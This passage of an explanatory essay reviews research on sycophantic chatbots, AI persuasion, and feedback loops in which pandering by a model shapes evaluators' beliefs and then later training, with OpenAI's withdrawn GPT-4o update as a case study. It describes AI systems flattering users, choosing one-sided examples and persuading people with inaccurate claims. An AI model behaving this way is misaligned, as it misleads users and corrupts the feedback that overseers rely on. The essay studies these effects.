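In the first experiment, the reported figures imply that participants' average rating of how far they were in the right was about 3.3 after criticism and 5.3 after endorsement. The scale's midpoint was 4, so a single reply was enough to decide whether the average participant felt in the right. The difference was smaller among people discussing real conflicts, at about 4.2 and 5.2, and on average they leaned towards their own side either way. The study had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. Some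 of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from endorsement making them surer.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports similar results for politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. A chatbot that validated people but gave them the facts on both sides might therefore stay pleasant without hardening their opinions.

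Agreement can also do harm by preventing people from learning. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths prove that when a chatbot chooses examples to fit rational people's guesses, and those people mistake the examples for a fair sample, the group as a whole learns nothing. Each person grows surer of their own first guess, much as in the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated, but the average probability people assign to each possible answer stays the same.

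Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. GPT-5.1 then supplied further sequences that obeyed the rule. When these came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the researchers told the model to choose sequences that fitted each person's guess, 8.4% did. When the model had no instructions about which sequences to choose, only 5.9% did. This last group's confidence rose about as much as that of the group given sequences chosen to fit their guesses.

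The effect is unusually clear in the puzzle because a sequence like 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the rule, so it can't reveal the mistake. But *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found a similar effect when novices used chatbots to solve problems. More of their wrong beliefs became correct or neutral when the chatbot was less sycophantic.

### How strong AI persuasion is and how long it lasts

Optimists can point to a large study showing that AI persuasion has limits. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. The most advanced models moved people's agreement by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

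The researchers also tried to make the models more persuasive by generating at least 12 candidate replies per turn and choosing the one that a reward model predicted would most change a person's mind. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for models that leading companies had already trained extensively. Training on approval selects for persuasion only indirectly, so it may add even less. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

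AI is nonetheless a strong persuader by human standards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

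The AI's advantage seemed to come from how much it said. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and it did no better than the debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

Most of the effect then faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of that change faded even sooner, within a week. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*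 (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants and the later result was barely significant.

Step 5 of the existing-errors argument, that attitude change is hard, is therefore only partly right. An AI model can often change someone's mind for a few hours, but the change seldom lasts a year. A brief change may be enough to affect training, because evaluators usually choose between answers immediately after reading them, when the effect is strongest. Their choices stay in the developer's data even if they later return to their earlier views.

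Repetition could also partly offset the fading. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40% of the effect remains after a month, and they have a similar conversation every month. They will eventually start each conversation about 7 points from their original view and finish it about 17 points away. This assumes that every conversation has as much effect as the first, which is probably too pessimistic. But the 2026 follow-up found more of the effect left after several months than there would be if it kept fading at this rate.

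### How errors reach the next round

Reinforced beliefs carry over most directly through evaluators who have used earlier versions of the model. This matters most when users rate their own conversations, because the model is then scored by people it has already made more confident in their beliefs. Paid evaluators are less exposed, since they usually judge answers to other people's questions. But they may use AI models outside work, or consult one while checking an answer, as the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study did.

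Developers often reuse feedback from earlier rounds, which can carry errors forward even if nobody's beliefs change. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of training, each with new comparisons and a new reward model. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the other methods they tried, such as using only the newest comparisons.

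Repeated rounds improved training in this experiment. Each new round let the evaluator mark down answers that the previous reward model had overrated, so the gap between the reward model's scores and the evaluator's own narrowed. The gap never closed completely, and most methods gained little after the third round. The model being trained could also carry errors forward. Restarting each round from the original model reliably avoided this, while versions that continued from an already trained model often failed to recover from early mistakes.

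But the evaluator in this experiment was a larger reward model that stayed the same throughout, and the researchers treated its judgements as correct. The study shows that repeated training can bring a model closer to its evaluator, but it can't show what happens when the evaluator changes too.

If evaluators' beliefs change, keeping old feedback can help or hurt. Suppose their beliefs get worse, so that 5%, 7%, 9% and 11% of their choices are mistaken in four rounds of equal size. Combining all four gives an error rate of 8%, which is better than the 11% in the latest round. If their beliefs improve instead, from 11% to 5%, the combined rate is still 8%, which is worse than the latest round's 5% because of the older mistakes.

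Models' answers also become training data. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on good answers written by people or by existing models. If an existing model panders, some of that behaviour can pass to its successor even if no evaluator approves it again. Filtering out sycophantic answers may not prevent this, because *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that a model could pick up sycophancy from examples that did not look sycophantic.

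Finally, a developer may replace human evaluators with an AI judge trained on the evaluators' past choices. The judge will keep any mistakes it learned from them, even after the evaluators have changed their minds. Adding more judges may not help much, because AI judges make many of the same errors.

### A simple model of growing error

A short formula shows how such effects could accumulate. Let e be the share of evaluators' beliefs that are mistaken, and e′ the share one round later:

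e′ = e + g·e(1 − e) − c·e

The first change, g·e(1 − e), is the growth in mistakes from reinforcement. It depends on e, the mistakes the model can learn and repeat, and on 1 − e, the correct beliefs it can still overturn. The second change, c·e, represents the mistakes people correct between rounds by checking facts, talking to others or learning from experience. Epidemiologists use the same kind of equation for infections that people can catch more than once.

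If 5% of beliefs are mistaken at the start, g is 0.3 and c is 0.1, then reinforcement adds 1.4 percentage points in the first round and correction removes 0.5, leaving 5.9% mistaken. The table shows how this share changes if the process continues, and how the result depends on correction.

| Correction per round (c) | Mistaken after ten rounds | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 23% | 67% |
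| 0.2 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 4.3% | falls slowly towards zero |
| 0.4 | 1.6% | falls towards zero |

In this model, a small error grows if reinforcement (g) is stronger than correction (c) and shrinks if reinforcement is weaker. A growing error levels off at 1 − c/g. Nobody has measured g or c for AI training, so the figures above are not a forecast.

The formula is consistent with much of the existing-errors argument. If e is zero, it stays at zero, because the model has no mistakes to repeat. But the limit on the damage can rise from 5% to 23% in ten rounds. Quizzing evaluators and correcting half of their mistakes at the start would only delay this rise. With g at 0.3 and c at 0.1, an error rate of 2.5% returns to 5% after four rounds and reaches 13% after ten.

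Optimists have a good argument that g must be small. For the share of mistakes to grow, people who were right have to become wrong and stay wrong until they next give feedback, and the follow-up studies suggest that most of the effect of a single conversation doesn't last that long. The argument would be stronger if people had only one conversation per round, but many talk to the same model every day.

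Pandering to people who are already mistaken lowers c instead, because someone who has become surer of a mistake is less likely to look for evidence against it. The puzzle experiment suggests that this effect can be large, since people who saw sequences chosen at random were five times as likely to find the rule as people who used the ordinary chatbot. In the table, a fall in c from 0.4 to 0.1 turns a shrinking error into a growing one, even if the model becomes no more persuasive.

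Other people are also an important source of correction. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests one way people might lose some of that correction. An accurate AI model can do some of the correcting instead, but this may not make people better judges. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot helped people tell true claims from false ones in every session, but their accuracy without it fell over four weeks.

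### Feedback loops in experiments

Glickman and Sharot (2024) come closest to measuring a feedback loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers then said "sad" 65% of the time.

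Next, a new group of people judged similar sets, saw the model's answer to each and could change their own. Before working with the model, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. In the last block of trials with it, they answered "sad" 61% of the time before seeing the model's answer to each set. When the researchers replaced the model with people, the bias did not grow. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model, but in only 11% of disagreements with another person.

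The model amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. They were right only 63% of the time, so the model could not predict many of their answers from the faces alone, and favouring the more common answer improved its predictions. To test this explanation, Glickman and Sharot trained the model on correct answers after switching 3% of them to "sad", and its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it classified every set as sad. Inconsistent evaluators may therefore do more damage than their average bias suggests.

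In another experiment, people estimated what share of a group of moving dots was travelling to the right. They had no detectable bias at first. After working with an algorithm that overestimated the share by about 25 points, they overestimated it by 2.7 points themselves, and by 5.0 points in a longer follow-up. They acquired this new error even though the algorithm gave them no arguments. They also underestimated its influence, believing that an accurate algorithm had affected them more, although the two had equal effects.

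With such errors added to the formula, mistakes can appear even if there were none at the start. For example, if the model also turns 1% of correct beliefs into mistakes each round, and g is 0.3 and c is 0.4, the share of mistakes settles at about 7.5% instead of falling towards zero.

Both results come from quick visual judgements, where people have little reason to trust their first impression. Someone who knows that a flu shot can't cause flu has better grounds to resist an AI that says otherwise. Glickman and Sharot also did not train a new model on the second group's answers, so they measured one turn of the loop but not whether the effect would keep growing. The loop can also work in people's favour, as the accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

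Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analysed what would happen if the loop did continue. In their model, many users and one AI try to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes a new measurement every round, with random error but no bias. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, and the users update on it. Correlation neglect now occurs in both directions. The users treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI earlier, and the AI treats the users' beliefs as independent in the same way.

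They prove that the outcome depends on

(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each user's confidence and λ₂ is the weight that users give to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other side's belief as much as one's own. If the product is no more than 1, the users' beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes ever more certain of a value that is wrong. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

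Nobody in this model starts with a systematic mistake, so the model is another counterexample to the existing-errors argument in the narrow sense. But the theorem proves only that the final value is wrong, not that it is far from the truth. If users' early errors are independent, a large group's first average should be nearly right, and so should the value it settles on. Lock-in would do more harm where users share an error, because later evidence could no longer correct it. Qiu and colleagues add that fact-checking, and knowledge that the AI gains from sources other than its users, would counteract lock-in.

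The researchers also looked for signs of the loop in a public collection of real conversations from about 167,000 ChatGPT users. After each of three model updates, the range of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion began to narrow faster, or to widen more slowly. Over the longer term, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a significant decline. They call the evidence preliminary, and a narrower range of ideas doesn't mean that the ideas are wrong.

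### Whether developers would notice

A developer who tests each new version may still fail to stop the loop, because tests can miss a gradual decline. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a developer who repeatedly tries out changes to a model and keeps the best one whenever it appears to improve the test score. Suppose that every change actually makes the model 0.5 points worse, but random variation makes the best one look like an improvement in 60% of rounds. After ten rounds, the developer will have accepted about six changes, each with a measured gain, and the model will be about 3 points worse. A larger test makes such mistakes rarer, but if it measures approval, it won't reveal pandering that users like.

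OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how approval can feed back into training and how people outside the loop can interrupt it. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' clicks, then tried it before release on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Approval was thus part of both the reward and the test of whether the reward had worked. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

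OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see from early usage, internal signals and users' comments that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback had helped cause the problem, but it also helped expose it once staff looked beyond the totals.

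This is evidence that users' ratings can reinforce pandering, but not that pandering changes users' beliefs and, through them, later ratings. OpenAI did not report whether the update had changed what users thought, and it withdrew the model before it could use their feedback in another round of training. The update's flattery was also easy to recognise. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch if testers have doubts, even when users' ratings are good. Those checks should catch another change of that size, but they are less likely to catch a small shift in each update, especially if testers compare each version only with the one before.
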